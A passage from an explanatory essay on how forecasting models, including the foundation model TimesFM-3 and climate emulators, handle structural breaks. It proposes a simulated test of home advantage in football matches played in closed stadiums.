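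TimesFM-3 handled the jump slightly better than the classical methods. Its 80% ranges contained the outcome 83% to 89% of the time. The classical ranges were about twice as wide and contained it at least 97% of the time, because those methods had counted the jump as ordinary noise. When the researchers extended the forecasts to 48 steps, TimesFM-3 did badly on a process with no break. One set of series had grown and then levelled off near 200, but TimesFM-3's average forecast for them fell to 128.

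*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 models on simulated faults, including a change of regime in which a power grid goes into emergency operation while its sensors drop readings. But it alters only the history and scores the forecasts against the original future, so the new regime in effect disappears when the forecast begins, and the paper does not supply the missing break. A forecaster that recognises the change and expects it to last will do badly, while one that ignores its input altogether gets a perfect robustness score.

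Under the regime fault, the median error rose by 9% for an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, by about 27,000% for a rule that repeats the last value, and by 87,000% for a TimesFM foundation model. This is a serious problem for anyone whose sensors fail, but it does not show that foundation models cope badly with real structural breaks, where following the new data is usually the right response.

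Climate researchers have built a simulated break that tests first forecasts. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tests an ocean emulator, a fast learned imitation of a physical ocean model, under the conditions of 6,000 years ago. The physical model's run under those conditions serves as the right answer. The emulator reproduced the large-scale patterns and the seasons but had trouble with the ocean's interior. Across stages of training, better scores on the usual error measures did not guarantee better results for the ancient climate. The researchers chose that period partly because, unlike an attendance of zero, it does not require values far outside the training data.

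### A simulation for the stadiums

The stadium case can have a test of the same kind, with a break that the forecaster hears about and a truth that the researcher sets. Each simulated match follows this equation:

margin = strength gap + c × crowd + v × venue + t × distance + noise

As before, *crowd* is 1 in a full stadium and 0 in an empty one, *venue* is 1 because the home side is on its own ground, and *distance* is the length of the visitors' journey divided by the average length. The three effects add up to 0.26 goals. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.6 goals, roughly what team ratings leave unexplained in real matches. We can estimate t from matches in full stadiums because journeys vary in length, but we cannot separate c from v.

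The procedure has five steps:

1. Create a simulated world by drawing c at random between 0 and 0.26, and divide the rest equally between v and t.
2. Generate 10,000 training matches, of which m are closed and the others full.
3. Train each learner on them. Then close every stadium, tell the learner, and record its first forecast for equal teams and an average journey.
4. Count the forecast as right if it is within 0.05 goals of the true value, 0.26 − c.
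5. Repeat this in many worlds, and raise m until the learner is right in 80% of them.

Keeping the total at 10,000 matters because a learner might otherwise improve just by having more data. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) takes the same precaution with climate emulators. It compares training with and without simulations in which carbon dioxide varies at random, using 90 years of data in both cases.

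Drawing a new c for each world also matters, because if c were always 0.13 goals, a learner could pass every time by halving home advantage.

For simple learners, the researcher can calculate the answers from the equation and use them to check the program. These figures assume that the learners know the teams' strengths.

| Learner | Closed matches needed |
|---|---|
| Forecasts the average home margin and has no crowd variable | About 7,700 |
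| Halves the home advantage of full stadiums | Never enough (right in 38% of worlds) |
| Regression with a crowd variable | About 1,700 |
| The same, but assumes that the crowd supplies between none and all of home advantage | About 1,100 |

The learner without a crowd variable forecasts empty grounds correctly only when more than three quarters of its training matches are closed, and by then it is usually wrong about full stadiums. The regression's forecast for an empty ground uses only the m closed matches, so its standard error is 1.6/√m. With 160 closed matches, the number Reade and colleagues found, it would be right in only 31% of worlds. Halving is right more often, so a rule of thumb was a reasonable choice in May 2020.

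A neural network or a random forest needs the actual simulation. The regression is a demanding benchmark for them because it starts with the correct form of the equation, which they have to learn.

The researcher can then add the complications of a real break one at a time, such as how the crowd's effect varies with its size. Suppose a half-full stadium provides 80% of the effect of a full one, and the training data include full and half-full stadiums but no closed ones. A straight line through the two crowd sizes predicts only 40% of the true loss when a full stadium closes. The forecast is still right in the 32% of worlds where the crowd matters so little that the mistake is small. Training on more matches does not improve the forecast.

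Another is a disturbance that all the closed matches share, such as a layoff. If it shifts home advantage by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 goals, and all the closed training matches come from a single closure, the regression can be right about the crowd in at most 68% of worlds, however many matches it gets. If the matches come from four separate closures, each with its own disturbance, about 2,900 of them are enough.
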